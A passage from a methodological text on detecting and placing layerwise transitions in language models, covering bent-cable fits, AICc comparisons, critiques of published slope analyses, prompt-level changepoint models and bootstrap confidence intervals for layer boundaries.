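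$$m(\ell) = a + b\,\ell + c\,q(\ell), \qquad q(\ell) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell < \tau-\gamma \\[2pt] \dfrac{(\ell-\tau+\gamma)^2}{4\gamma} & \text{if } |\ell-\tau| \le \gamma \\[6pt] \ell-\tau & \text{if } \ell > \tau+\gamma \end{cases}$$

The bend is centred at $\tau$ and extends $\gamma$ layers to each side. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the bent cable becomes an ordinary kink. The analyst can therefore check whether the data rule out $\gamma = 0$ instead of assuming that the change is abrupt. Chiu and colleagues wrote the paper partly because researchers who fit two straight lines are often tempted to conclude that the change was abrupt, even though abruptness is an assumption of that model.

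Their method tries many pairs of $\tau$ and $\gamma$ and refits the other parameters for each. If $S$ is the squared error for one pair and $S_{\min}$ the lowest for any pair, those with

$$n \ln\frac{S}{S_{\min}} \le 5.99$$

form an approximate 95% confidence region. On a 12-layer curve, this admits every pair whose squared error is up to 1.65 times the minimum.

Chiu and colleagues applied the method to 21 years of sockeye salmon counts from a Canadian inlet where the population had collapsed. The best fit was a bend lasting from 1986 to 1998, but a sudden change of slope in 1993 and a curve that bent over the entire period were also highly consistent with the data. In contrast, 29 measurements from a physics experiment on flowing water ruled out a sudden change of slope at any reasonable confidence level.

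The two datasets are about the same size, so the difference must come from the noise. A bent cable and a kink with the same centre are furthest apart at the centre, by $c\gamma/4$. In simulations modelled on the salmon data, this distance was 1.2 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the confidence region seldom excluded a kink, even though the true curve had a bend. In simulations modelled on the physics data, the distance was 8.3 times the standard deviation. Even with noise that low, fewer than 70% of the best fits had a bend of zero width when the true curve had a kink.

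Suppose a layerwise accuracy curve is flat at 50%, then rises by 7.5 points per layer, with a bend extending one layer to each side of the corner. The bend lifts the curve by at most 1.9 points, which is about half a standard error with 200 prompts and more than five with 20,000. Interpretability researchers can therefore reach a precision that fisheries biologists can't, although more prompts won't remove the network's own unevenness from layer to layer. If the whole bend fits between two neighbouring layers, the cable and the kink have the same values at every layer.

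The squared error often has a long, flat valley instead of a clear minimum, so Sonderegger's *bent.cable* software searches a full grid of centres and widths. The chi-square limit of 5.99 is least reliable near a kink, because the theory behind it requires a bend of nonzero width with data inside it. The *bentcableAR* package allows each error to depend on the ones before it, which is closer to how layers behave. However, a single curve of 12 points contains little information about this dependence, and the covariance between prompts is a better source.

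### Comparing shapes by AICc

Fitting a logistic gives the width of a transition only if the curve is roughly logistic. To compare it with other shapes, analysts often use AICc, a version of Akaike's criterion with a correction for small samples:

$$\text{AICc} = n\ln\frac{S}{n} + 2K + \frac{2K(K+1)}{n-K-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of layers and $K$ the number of estimated parameters, including the error variance. Lower values are better, and only the differences matter. For the invented curve, with a logistic fitted by hand:

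| Shape | Parameters | Squared error | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, rise, flat | 5 | 5.7 | 11 |
| Logistic | 5 | about 10 | about 18 |
| Straight line | 3 | 211.5 | 43.4 |
| One kink | 5 | 126.1 | 48.2 |
| One step | 4 | 242 | 49.8 |

The step model ranks last, over 30 units behind the logistic. Its fit is off by 11 points at layer 7, so it would still rank last under quite different ways of counting the step's position as a parameter.

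The gap of about 7 between the top two shapes, which some analysts would call strong evidence, rests on residuals of less than 2 points. AICc estimates the noise from these same residuals, giving about 0.7 points for the best shape. With 200 prompts and a standard error of 3.2 points, dividing the two shapes' squared errors by the square of the standard error would leave a difference of only 0.4. AICc also treats the 12 layers as independent observations. Errors shared by neighbouring layers can produce smooth deviations of a point or two, as large as the difference between the two shapes.

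One of the top two shapes has two kinks and the other has none. The curve therefore rules out a sudden jump in level but provides little evidence about whether its slope changes suddenly. *Power Steps to Perfection*, a Psychonomic Society article on how people improve with practice, similarly notes that a smooth curve often describes an apparent step at least as well as a step does, and that identifying a step takes a very large number of observations.

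### The Ignition Index

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) uses the logistic slope to measure how abruptly whole models process information. The idea comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which a stimulus above some threshold "ignites" and becomes available throughout the brain. Rahbar asked whether information in language models builds up in a similar all-or-none way, and whether this depends on attention.

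The study compares nine standard, or feedforward, transformers with two Mamba models. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a running summary instead of using attention. A twelfth model, Huginn, passes its vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly. Rahbar trained linear probes at every layer on seven language tasks, such as telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and created six levels of signal by masking different fractions of the content words, from none to all. Rahbar then fitted a separate logistic function to each of the 504 combinations of model, task and signal level. The mean slope was 130.0 for the feedforward transformers and 68.7 for the Mamba models.

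The unit of these slopes is unclear. Rahbar defines the curve in terms of layer number, and a slope of 130 per layer would mean a transition 0.03 layers wide, far narrower than measurements taken once per layer could show. But the plots use depth as a fraction of the network. In that unit, a slope of 130 is 5.4 per layer in a 24-layer model, which gives a more plausible width of 0.8 layers.

The unit affects the comparison because the Mamba models have 48 and 64 layers, while the transformers have between 6 and 48. If every model's transition took up the same fraction of its depth, slopes per layer would be about three times as high, on average, in the transformers because they are shallower. If every transition covered the same number of layers, slopes per unit of depth would be about twice as high in the Mamba models. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since the six-layer transformer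 has the lowest mean slope, but a comparison of architectures should control for it.

The published widths don't match the slopes. For example, GPT-2 XL has a mean slope of 135.3, which corresponds to a width of 4.39/135.3, or 0.03, but its published width is 31.4. Rahbar does not explain the calculation, but the widths are probably averages over individual fits. Two fits with slopes of 300 and 0.5 have a mean slope of about 150, which corresponds to a width of 0.03, but their widths are 0.015 and 8.8, which average 4.4. The two kinds of average can rank models differently, because the steepest fits dominate the mean slope and the flattest dominate the mean width.

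The averages for the two architectures raise a similar doubt. The two Mamba models have mean slopes of 111.5 and 78.9, but the mean given for the pair is 68.7. A combined average can't be lower than both of the averages it combines, so the figures must come from different sets of fits. Averaging the model means in the table gives about 149 for the transformers and 95 for Mamba, a gap of 57% instead of the 89% Rahbar reports.

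Rahbar gives a p-value below $10^{-13}$ for the difference between architectures. This test treats each combination of model, task and signal level as a separate observation, although only two of the eleven models are state-space models. A rank test with one mean per model gives a p-value of about 0.22. Even that is too low, because models from the same family are not independent.

Each model's mean slope also has a 95% bootstrap interval (BCa, 2,000 resamples). Rahbar does not specify whether sentences, layers, tasks or fitted slopes were resampled. The interval for the smaller Mamba model runs from 29.0 to 203.5, about twice as wide as resampling its 42 slopes individually could produce, even if they were as spread out as possible between 0 and 300. Resampling the seven tasks could produce an interval this wide. If Rahbar did that, the interval describes how much the mean slope might change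 with other tasks, but not with other sentences.

Another problem is that Rahbar capped slopes at 300, and 116 of the 504 fits (23%) reached the cap. Some of these transitions were extremely abrupt, but most of the capped fits came from heavily masked inputs, where accuracy was near chance and there was hardly any transition to measure. The capped fits alone contribute about 69 to the overall mean slope, and with a cap of 1,000 they could have contributed 230.

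Rahbar argues that leaving out the capped fits strengthens the result. Without them, the means for the two architectures fall to 77.2 and 36.4. Their ratio rises from 1.89 to 2.12, but their difference shrinks from 61.3 to 40.8, so whether the gap widens depends on how one measures it. Leaving out the capped fits also discards the most abrupt transitions, which the index is supposed to detect. It would be better to exclude curves whose accuracy barely rises, using a rule fixed in advance, and to record the remaining steep fits as "narrower than the resolution limit". The median width would then not depend on the cap, provided fewer than half of the fits were in that group.

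As a control, Rahbar shuffled the labels of the probing tasks, so that the probes had nothing to learn. The mean slope was 11.8, compared with 113.1 for the real labels. Six of the eleven models in this control scored exactly 0.0 on every task, which is surprising because a flat, noisy curve doesn't determine a slope. A logistic with no range fits it equally well at any slope, and in the main experiment near-chance curves often ended up at the cap. An exact zero looks more like a default value than an estimate. Even if the zeros are correct, the control only separates curves that contain information from curves that don't, so a measurement that rose in a straight line through the network could also pass.

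The most relevant comparison for an all-or-none theory is between a line, a logistic and a step. Rahbar planned this comparison using AICc, with the sensible rule that a step must beat the logistic by at least 4 units to be preferred, but does not report the outcome. Judging by the plots, the Mamba curves may well be flatter than the transformer curves, but the size of the difference and whether attention causes it remain open questions.

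### When abrupt changes average to a smooth one

Suppose that on every prompt a measurement jumps from 0 to 1 at a single layer, but the layer differs between prompts:

| Layer | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that jump here | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Average over all prompts | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Each prompt's value jumps straight from 0 to 1, so the average at each layer is the share of prompts that have already jumped. The average takes three layers to rise from 10% to 90%. This width measures how much the boundary's position varies between prompts, not how fast any one prompt changes.

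Psychologists found the same problem in learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's 1956 warning that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. Gallistel and colleagues argued in 2004 that only the records of individual subjects reveal the true shape. *The acquisition of conditioned responding* supports this with an example in which every animal learns in one step and is equally likely to do so at any moment. The group average is then an exponential curve identical to the one predicted by the standard theory of gradual learning, so a good fit to the average can't confirm that theory.

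Averaging can also mislead a formal comparison of models. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, a study of surgical training, participants tied the same knot 69 times. A model with one phase of improvement fitted most individual learning curves better than a model with two, but the two-phase model fitted the group curves better. If a layerwise curve is averaged over prompts, AICc could likewise select a shape that no single prompt's curve has.

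The average over prompts can't jump by more between two layers than the prompt with the largest jump does. If a measurement always lies between 0 and 1 and its average goes from 0 to 1 between two adjacent layers, every prompt's measurement must have made the same jump. A sharp change in the average is therefore good evidence of sharp changes on individual prompts, but a smooth change in the average can come from either sharp or smooth ones.

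### A changepoint for each prompt

Activation patching and the logit lens give a value for every prompt at every layer, so a histogram of these values at one or two layers in the middle of the transition would distinguish an abrupt change from a smooth one. In the example, the average at layer 11 is 0.3. If all prompts changed gradually together, their values would cluster around 0.3. If each prompt jumped, about 30% of the values would be near 1 and the rest near 0. This check doesn't work for probe accuracy, because a probe is either right or wrong on each prompt. The probe's score before thresholding is more useful.

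The obvious next step is to fit a logistic to every prompt and look at the spread of the midpoints. But a curve for a single prompt is noisy, so its estimated midpoint will be off, and the estimates will be more spread out than the true midpoints. A random-changepoint model separates the two sources of spread by fitting all prompts at once:

$$y_{i\ell} = a_i + \frac{\delta_i}{1+e^{-\kappa(\ell-\tau_i)}} + e_{i\ell}, \qquad \tau_i \sim N(\mu, \omega^2)$$

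Each prompt $i$ has its own levels and midpoint $\tau_i$. The model estimates the typical midpoint $\mu$, the standard deviation $\omega$ of midpoints between prompts, and the width of the transition within a prompt, $4.39/\kappa$. A paper could then report that processing changes within one layer on a given prompt, and that the location of this change varies by about two layers between prompts.

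For pure steps, the calculation is easier, because a network with $L$ layers has only $L-1$ places for a step. If $\pi_k$ is the share of prompts that jump after layer $k$, the likelihood of one prompt's data is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \pi_k \, p(y_i \mid \text{step after layer } k)$$

The researcher chooses the shares, levels and noise that maximise the product of these likelihoods over all prompts. Adding a share $\pi_0$ of prompts with no step is sensible, because otherwise the model has to place a step even in a curve that never changes.

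If only the average curve and a rough idea of the spread are available, an approximate correction is possible. The variances add up, so that

$$\frac{\pi^2 s_{\text{average}}^2}{3} \approx \omega^2 + \frac{\pi^2 s_{\text{prompt}}^2}{3}$$

where $\pi$ is now the usual constant. An average curve with $s = 1$ has a width of 4.4 layers. If midpoints vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 layers, the width within a prompt is only about 2.5 layers.

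Because deviations accumulate in the residual stream, fitting a model with independent errors can also produce a step specific to one prompt when that prompt has only drifted. The researcher can check for this by simulating prompts that all follow the same smooth curve, with errors as correlated as the real ones, and fitting the random-changepoint model to them. If the fit also finds widely spread steps in the simulated data, the steps in the real data are weak evidence of abrupt changes.

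Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, suggest another remedy for animal learning curves, which is to align them at the moment each animal reaches a set level of performance before averaging. For a network, this would mean shifting each prompt's curve so that its boundary falls at zero. Alignment recovers abrupt changes that ordinary averaging hides, but it can also create false ones. For example, if each series is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 and is aligned at its first value above 1, the average is about −0.3 before that point, 1.5 at it and 0 afterwards, which looks like a sudden event. Researchers can avoid this by measuring each prompt twice, for instance by patching with two different corrupted versions, and using one set of measurements to locate the boundaries and the other to compute the average.

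### When the metric sharpens a gradual change

A metric can also make a smooth change look abrupt. Suppose the right answer's score lead over its closest rival grows by 0.5 at every layer and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the model counts as correct when the lead is positive, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% in only 1.5 layers.

Plotting probabilities can also make a steady change look abrupt. With two possible answers, a logit lens that gives the right one a lead of $m$ logits assigns it a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. If the lead grows by $\kappa$ per layer, it plots as a straight line, but the probability follows a logistic curve with slope parameter $\kappa$. Both scales are valid, but an analyst who reports a transition in the probability should also plot the lead.

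In Moore and Kuchibhotla's work, mice learned to lick after one tone and not after another. When the researchers looked only at whether a mouse licked, learning seemed to start late. But the delay before each lick showed that the mice had begun to hesitate at the wrong tone much earlier.

In language models, a transition can appear in one measure and not in another. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports two measures for arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, labelled linear and MLP. The linear measure rises from 0.004 at layer 20 to 0.686 by layer 23, while the MLP measure stays between 0.85 and 0.91 from layer 18 to the last layer. Judging by the labels, both measure how well a readout recovers the answer. If so, the information was already present, and its format changes around layer 21.

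In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as a person's country of citizenship. For each answer and layer, Rana calculated a centroid, the average of the last token's vector over the questions that received that answer. "Readability" is the share of new questions whose vector is closest to the centroid of the model's own answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, readability jumps from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15.

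Readability works like a threshold, because a question counts only if the right centroid is the nearest. Rana also calculated a continuous measure, "tightness", which compares the distances between centroids with the scatter of questions around them. Tightness keeps rising for about ten layers after the jump in readability. In the four models, the two steps around the jump account for 16% to 32% of the total rise in tightness on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5% to 13% if the rise were even. So tightness rises faster where readability jumps, but most of its rise happens at other layers. Rana therefore describes the convergence as "not instantaneous".

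The two measures may also differ because Rana rescaled the vectors before measuring readability, so that their 128 main directions counted equally, but measured tightness on the original vectors. Part of the jump could therefore come from the rescaling instead of the nearest-centroid rule. Calculating tightness on the rescaled vectors would separate the two explanations.

An intervention gives independent evidence of a change at this layer. Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and shifted the vector by the difference between the wrong answer's centroid and the right one's. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the answers. Afterwards, the success rate grew with depth, reaching 83% to 97% near the end of the network. The shifts also grew with depth, so the rates at different layers aren't directly comparable. Among shifts of similar size (5% to 8% of the vector's length),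 those before the jump corrected at most 1% of answers, while those at the first layer tested at or after the jump corrected 4% to 16%. This supports an onset near the layer where readability jumps, but the low success rate just after it fits a gradual build-up better than an abrupt change.

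## Intervals on the boundary and the bootstrap over prompts

Repeating a study many times with new prompts would show directly how far its boundary moves, but this is usually impractical. The bootstrap imitates the repeats by drawing new datasets from the prompts the researcher already has.

### Resampling whole prompts

Suppose the measurements form a table with one row for each of $N$ prompts and one column for each layer. The prompt bootstrap has five steps:

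1. Draw $N$ rows with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Keep each row whole.
2. Average the drawn rows to get a new curve.
3. Apply the full boundary rule to this curve, including any smoothing, rescaling and search.
4. Store the resulting layer.
5. Repeat, for example 2,000 times.

The best single step in the invented accuracy curve comes after layer 6. With 200 prompts and independent errors, it would also fall there in roughly 54% of resamples, after layer 7 in 42%, and after layers 5 and 8 in about 2% each.

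Peštová and Pešta (2015), in *Testing Structural Changes in Panel Data with Small Fixed Panel Size*, resample in a similar way to test for a change in insurance claims. Each row is a company and each column a year, with perhaps 10 to 15 years. They subtract each company's average on each side of the estimated change, then draw whole rows of the residuals. This preserves the correlation between years, so they don't have to estimate it.

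The researcher should draw related prompts as a group. A question and its three rewordings are closer to one observation than to four, so drawing them separately would make the interval too narrow.

Standard regression bootstraps resample single data points or residuals, and neither suits a layerwise curve. Drawing 12 layers with replacement leaves out any given layer, including those next to the boundary, about 35% of the time. It also treats the layers as a random sample from a larger population, although a repeat of the study would measure the same 12 layers.

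Resampling residuals keeps the layers but treats misfit as noise. In the invented curve, the step after layer 6 misses the accuracy at layer 7 by 11 points, because accuracy is still rising there. A residual bootstrap might move that miss to layer 3, as if it were a random error that could occur at any layer. The misses also stay about the same size as prompts are added, so the interval would be about as wide with 20,000 prompts as with 200, even though the standard error falls from 3.2 points to 0.3. Shuffling residuals between layers also destroys the cross-layer correlation.

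### When to retrain the probes

For activation patching, the researcher can run the bootstrap from the table of measurements alone. For probes, resampling the test prompts is enough if the claim is about these particular trained probes. If the claim is about what a linear probe can read from each layer, the researcher should also resample the training examples and retrain every probe each time. The same applies to anything else estimated from prompts, such as the average vectors used for steering.

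The researcher should split the original prompts into training and test sets once, keeping groups of related prompts together, and then resample with replacement within each set. If the researcher resamples before splitting, copies of the same prompt can end up in both sets. With an 80/20 split, about 55% of the test items would have a copy in the training set, which would inflate the probe's test accuracy. The inflation may also differ between layers, which could move the boundary.

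Retrained probes will often be slightly worse than the originals, because a resampled training set contains only about 63% of the original examples, plus duplicates. Under a rule that picks the first layer to reach 60% accuracy, this can push the boundary later in most resamples. The researcher should compare the average resampled curve with the original one, and treat the interval with caution if the two differ much.

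### Percentile and BCa intervals

The simplest interval is the percentile interval, which for 95% confidence runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the stored layers. In the example, it covers layers 6 and 7, but it would start at layer 5 if the share of resamples at that layer rose from 2% to 3%. With 2,000 resamples, this share has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so another run of the same bootstrap could give a different interval. Reporting the share of resamples at each layer avoids this problem.

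The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) adjusts which percentiles to use. The bias correction is

$$z_0 = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of resamples below the original estimate})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The acceleration $a$ allows the spread of the estimate to depend on its true value. To calculate it, the researcher leaves out one prompt at a time. If $d_i$ is the average of these leave-one-out estimates minus the estimate without prompt $i$, then

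$$a = \frac{\sum_i d_i^3}{6\left(\sum_i d_i^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

The ends of the 95% interval are the percentiles

$$\Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 \pm 1.96}{1 - a(z_0 \pm 1.96)}\right)$$

With $z_0 = a = 0$, these are the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

BCa works well for many quantities that vary continuously, such as the midpoint of a sigmoid, but poorly for a layer number. Leaving out one prompt rarely changes the selected layer, so every $d_i$ is often zero and $a$ becomes zero divided by zero. The bias correction also depends on how the software counts ties. In the example, 2% of resamples fall below layer 6, but 56% fall at or below it. If we set $a$ to zero, the first count gives an interval containing only layer 5, which excludes the estimate, and the second gives layers 6 to 8.

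### Why the location of a jump is a hard case

The bootstrap can also fail for a changepoint whose position is continuous. Seijo and Sen (2011), in *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap*, study the model

$$Y = \begin{cases} \alpha_0 + \varepsilon & \text{if } Z \le \zeta_0 \\ \beta_0 + \varepsilon & \text{if } Z > \zeta_0 \end{cases}$$

The observations are independent pairs $(Y, Z)$. The position $Z$ is random and can take any value in a range, so a larger sample has more positions close to the jump at $\zeta_0$.

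The boundary estimate depends heavily on the few observations nearest the jump, and its distribution isn't normal even in large samples. A bootstrap resample contains only positions from the original data, with some repeated and some missing. The resampled estimates therefore reflect the gaps between positions in that dataset, and this problem doesn't disappear as the dataset grows.

In one simulation, Seijo and Sen compared two variances. If the standard bootstrap worked, resampled estimates would vary around the true changepoint with twice the variance of the original estimate. The variances were 64.0 and 7.6, a ratio of more than eight. They also measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true changepoint, in four versions of the model with 50 to 500 observations:

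| Bootstrap | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Resampling pairs (standard) | 79–83% |
| Resampling residuals | 73–90% |
| Smoothed | 93–96% |
| $m$ out of $n$, with $m = n^{4/5}$ | 87–91% |

Statisticians call a bootstrap inconsistent if its distribution does not approach the true one as the data grow. Seijo and Sen argue that resampling pairs and resampling residuals are both inconsistent. They prove that the function whose maximum defines the resampled estimate has no stable limit, but acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved the same for the estimate itself.

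### Does the failure carry over to layers?

The argument does not carry over directly to a network with a fixed number of layers. More prompts add no new positions, and every prompt contributes a value at every layer. The boundary is then chosen from at most $L-1$ gaps, using averages that the prompt bootstrap reproduces well. *Estimation in Discrete Parameter Models* (Choirat and Seri, 2012) studies problems of this kind, where the parameter can take only finitely many values. If one gap truly fits best, then with enough prompts the original data and nearly all resamples will give that gap as the estimate.

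Bai proved this for short panels, and Peštová and Pešta prove it for a rule that can also return "no change". Their proof requires the change to be large relative to the noise in a single row. With 10 columns, independent errors and a change after the fifth column, the change must be at least about 1.7 times the noise, and adding rows doesn't lower this minimum. A 3-point jump in probe accuracy would fall far short, because a single prompt's score of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of about 46 points.

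The bootstrap is still unreliable when several layers fit almost equally well. Suppose two layers would tie exactly if the researcher had unlimited prompts. In a real study, one of them fits better by chance, so it also tends to fit better in the resamples. Across such studies, the share of resamples that select a particular one of the two layers is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A split of 90% to 10% or more extreme therefore occurs in one study out of five, although neither layer is better.

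The bootstrap does worse when many layers tie. If ten layers tie for the highest true accuracy and their errors are independent, then in over a third of studies the first of them will have the highest accuracy in fewer than 2.5% of resamples, and the percentile interval will exclude it. The bootstrap is therefore a poor choice for finding the peak of a flat curve.

The bootstrap can also fail for kinks. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) shows that, in a broad class of problems, the standard bootstrap fails whenever the estimate isn't approximately normal in large samples. A kink between two layers moves smoothly when the averages change slightly, so the bootstrap should work. When the kink is exactly at a layer, its estimated position follows different formulas to the left and right of that layer, and the large-sample distribution isn't normal. Both kinks in the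 flat-rise-flat shape fitted to the invented curve are at or very near a layer.

### Smoothed and m-out-of-n bootstraps

The smoothed bootstrap had the best coverage in Seijo and Sen's simulations. It estimates a smooth density for the positions, draws new positions that can fall between the original ones, and adds resampled residuals to the fitted step. It can't be used directly on a network, because layers have only whole-number positions. A researcher could instead choose a boundary that varies continuously, such as the midpoint of a sigmoid or the interpolated point where a curve crosses a threshold, and apply the ordinary prompt bootstrap to it.

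The $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap draws only $m$ observations from the $n$ in each resample. For the theory to hold, $m$ has to grow with $n$ but become an ever smaller fraction of it. The smaller resamples are noisier, so layers that fit almost equally well are selected at more similar rates. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, describe choosing $m$ as a way to set how sensitive the bootstrap is to near-ties between ranks. For the invented curve with 2,100 prompts, the ordinary bootstrap selects layer 7 in about 32% of resamples. With $m = 2{,}100^{4/5}$, or about 455 prompts, it selects layer 7 in 41%.

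There is no generally accepted way to choose $m$, and Seijo and Sen note that the intervals usually change with $m$. Their method also shrinks the spread of the resampled estimates to correct for the smaller sample. With layers, this would turn a shift of one layer into one of about 0.2 layers, which has no clear meaning. It seems more sensible to leave the results unscaled and use them as a cautious list of candidate layers.

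### Keeping every layer that fits about as well

Researchers can also build a confidence set for the boundary by inverting a test. For each layer $k$, they test the hypothesis that $k$ is the boundary, and they keep the layers for which the test doesn't reject that hypothesis.

Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, do this for any problem where the goal is to find the option with the smallest average. Bai's summed search fits this description, because it picks the layer with the smallest average squared error over prompts. Their test of a candidate layer $r$ works as follows:

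1. Split the prompts into two halves.
2. In one half, find the strongest rival $s$. This is either the other layer with the smallest average error, or the one that beats $r$ by the most relative to the noise.
3. In the other half, subtract the error for $s$ from the error for $r$ on every prompt. Reject $r$ if the average difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero.

Choosing the rival on separate prompts keeps the choice from biasing the test. The method allows ties, strong correlation between layers and any number of candidates. In large samples, each layer that is truly best has at least a 95% chance of being in the set. If several layers tie for best, the chance that the set contains all of them can be below 95%, and Kim and Ramdas offer a modified version for that case. The main drawback is that splitting leaves only half the prompts for choosing the rival and half for the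 test.

For a step fitted to the averaged curve, a simpler comparison uses the difference between two squared errors, with a standard error from the prompt bootstrap. With 2,100 prompts, a step after layer 7 of the invented curve has a squared error 23 higher than a step after layer 6. The standard error of that difference is about 48, so layer 7 stays in the set. A step after layer 5 has a squared error 266 higher than one after layer 6, with a standard error of about 47, so layer 5 drops out. This comparison doesn't correct for choosing the best layer from the same data, which is why Kim and Ramdas split the prompts.

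The more traditional approach assumes that the curve is a step. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, review several versions from econometrics, including one that inverts a likelihood-ratio test. If the invented curve had a true step after layer 7, a step after layer 6 would fit better only if the measured value at layer 7 were about 12 points too high. That is nearly four standard errors with 200 prompts, so the test rejects layer 7 and keeps only layer 6, although 42% of bootstrap resamples select layer 7. The results conflict because the curve is not a step. The prompt bootstrap and the comparison of squared errors allow for this because they only estimate where a step fits best.

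Even when the model is right, getting both good coverage and short intervals is difficult. According to Casini and Perron, the intervals Bai proposed in 1997 for a single time series contain the true break too rarely when the break is small. Elliott and Müller's method has the most accurate coverage, but its confidence sets can include the entire sample even for very large breaks, for example when errors are correlated over time. The likelihood-ratio sets often have coverage above the stated 95% and are longer than Bai's intervals on average.

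Panel data pose a similar difficulty. *Common change point estimation in panel data* (Bhattacharjee, Banerjee and Michailidis, 2017) finds three different large-sample distributions for the estimate of a shared changepoint, depending on the size of the change. Since the analyst can't know which one applies, the paper develops an interval that adapts to the data.

### Bayesian posteriors and SMUCE

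A Bayesian analysis gives each layer a probability of being the boundary. If every position is equally likely beforehand, the errors are normal and independent with standard error $\sigma$, and the analyst has no prior information about the two levels, then approximately

$$P(\text{step after layer } k \mid \text{data}) \propto e^{-S(k)/2\sigma^2}$$

where $S(k)$ is the squared error. (The exact formula has another factor, which hardly differs between neighbouring layers in the middle of the network.) To form a 95% set, the analyst adds layers in order of probability until they total at least 95%. The set can have gaps.

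For the invented curve with 200 prompts, layer 6 gets about 75% of the posterior probability and layer 7 about 25%. With 2,100 prompts, layer 6 gets more than 99.99%, while the bootstrap still selects layer 7 in 32% of resamples. The posterior is this concentrated because the model allows only curves with exactly one step. A Bayesian analyst can fix this by including smooth curves among the possible models, but must then choose prior probabilities for the shapes.

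Frick, Munk and Sieling (2013), in *Multiscale Change-Point Inference*, developed a method called SMUCE that doesn't fix the number of steps in advance. It checks a proposed step function against the data over every run of neighbouring points within a level. In the form given by *Multiple Change-point Detection* (2015), with $\sigma$ written out, the statistic is

$$T = \max_{i \le j}\left[\frac{\sqrt{j-i+1}\;|\bar y_{ij} - \theta|}{\sigma} - \sqrt{2\log\frac{en}{j-i+1}}\right]$$

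Here $\bar y_{ij}$ is the average from point $i$ to point $j$, $\theta$ is the proposed level there, and $n$ is the number of points. The second term corrects for the large number of short runs. SMUCE accepts every step function for which $T$ is below a threshold $q$, then keeps those with the fewest steps. The interval for a changepoint covers its positions in the functions SMUCE keeps.

With 2,100 prompts, every one-step fit to the invented curve has a $T$ of about 7 or more, which noise alone would almost never produce. SMUCE would therefore add steps, which at least shows that one step is not enough, while the Bayesian calculation gives no sign of this.

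SMUCE's intervals can still be useful when the curve isn't a step function. *Multiscale Change-point Segmentation* (2017) shows how to turn them into weaker claims. In one example, it concludes with at least 90% confidence that a curve has at least one peak and one trough, and gives a region for each. In interpretability, a claim such as "accuracy rises somewhere between layers 5 and 9" would often be enough, and it doesn't require an abrupt change.

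The version above assumes that errors at different layers are independent and equally large. *Heterogeneous Change Point Inference* (2015) extends SMUCE to errors with unequal variances, and its intervals can be used with changepoints found by any other method. Correlation between errors at different layers remains a problem.

### Two candidate layers and differences between boundaries

Sometimes the boundaries estimated from the resamples fall into two groups. Suppose the boundary is at layer 8 in 55% of resamples, at layer 19 in 40%, and elsewhere in the rest. The average is around layer 12, where hardly any resample has its boundary, and the percentile interval includes every layer from 8 to 19. The researcher should report "layer 8 or layer 19" with both shares. This pattern suggests that the curve has two changes of similar size, so it is also worth fitting two steps and checking whether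 the measurement changes at different layers for different kinds of prompts.

Many claims are about the order of two boundaries, such as whether a user's opinion reaches the last token before the model retrieves its answer. If the researcher measured both boundaries on the same prompts, each resample should use the same drawn prompts for both:

1. Draw $N$ prompts with replacement.
2. Recompute both curves from these prompts and find both boundaries.
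3. Store the second boundary minus the first.

The interval for the difference comes from the stored differences. It can be much narrower than an interval computed by treating the two boundaries as independent, because a sample of unusually hard prompts may shift both boundaries in the same direction. If each boundary has a standard deviation of 2 layers and their correlation is 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.3 layers. Resampling the prompts separately for each curve would give 2.8 layers. A gap of 3 layers is 2.4 standard deviations in the first calculation and 1.1 in the second, so overlapping intervals don't show that two boundaries are the same.

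The same approach works for two models tested on the same prompts, although the researcher may want to measure depth as a fraction of each network's total depth. If the curves come from different prompts, the researcher should resample the prompts separately for each curve. The stored differences are still whole numbers and can form separate groups, so the researcher should report their full distribution.

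### The bootstrap in HalluSAE

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied sycophancy, bootstrap a published layer boundary in *HalluSAE*. They claim that hallucinations (plausible but false answers) arise through a phase transition in Gemma-2-9B. They place the transition at layers 23 to 35 of the model's 42, counting from 0.

At each layer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes the model's vector by a small number of active features. They define an answer's "energy" as the squared distance between its features and the average features of factual answers. If $\Delta E_\ell$ is the average energy of hallucinated answers minus that of factual ones, the growth rate is

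$$\gamma_\ell = \frac{\Delta E_\ell - \Delta E_{\ell-1}}{\Delta E_{\ell-1}}$$

The zone starts at the first layer where $\gamma$ is positive three times in a row and ends at the later layer with the largest $\Delta E$.

Chen and colleagues had 1,800 answers, half of them hallucinated. They drew 1,440 with replacement, located the zone again, and repeated this 1,000 times. Every layer from 23 to 35 was in the zone in at least 99.8% of resamples. They also tried 42 settings of the rule on the full data. From the counts and averages they report, the two boundaries fell as follows:

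| | 1,000 resamples | 42 settings of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the zone | Layer 23 in 998, later in 2 | Layer 23 in 30, layer 25 in 12 |
| End of the zone | Layer 35 in 681, layer 39 in 319 | Layer 35 |

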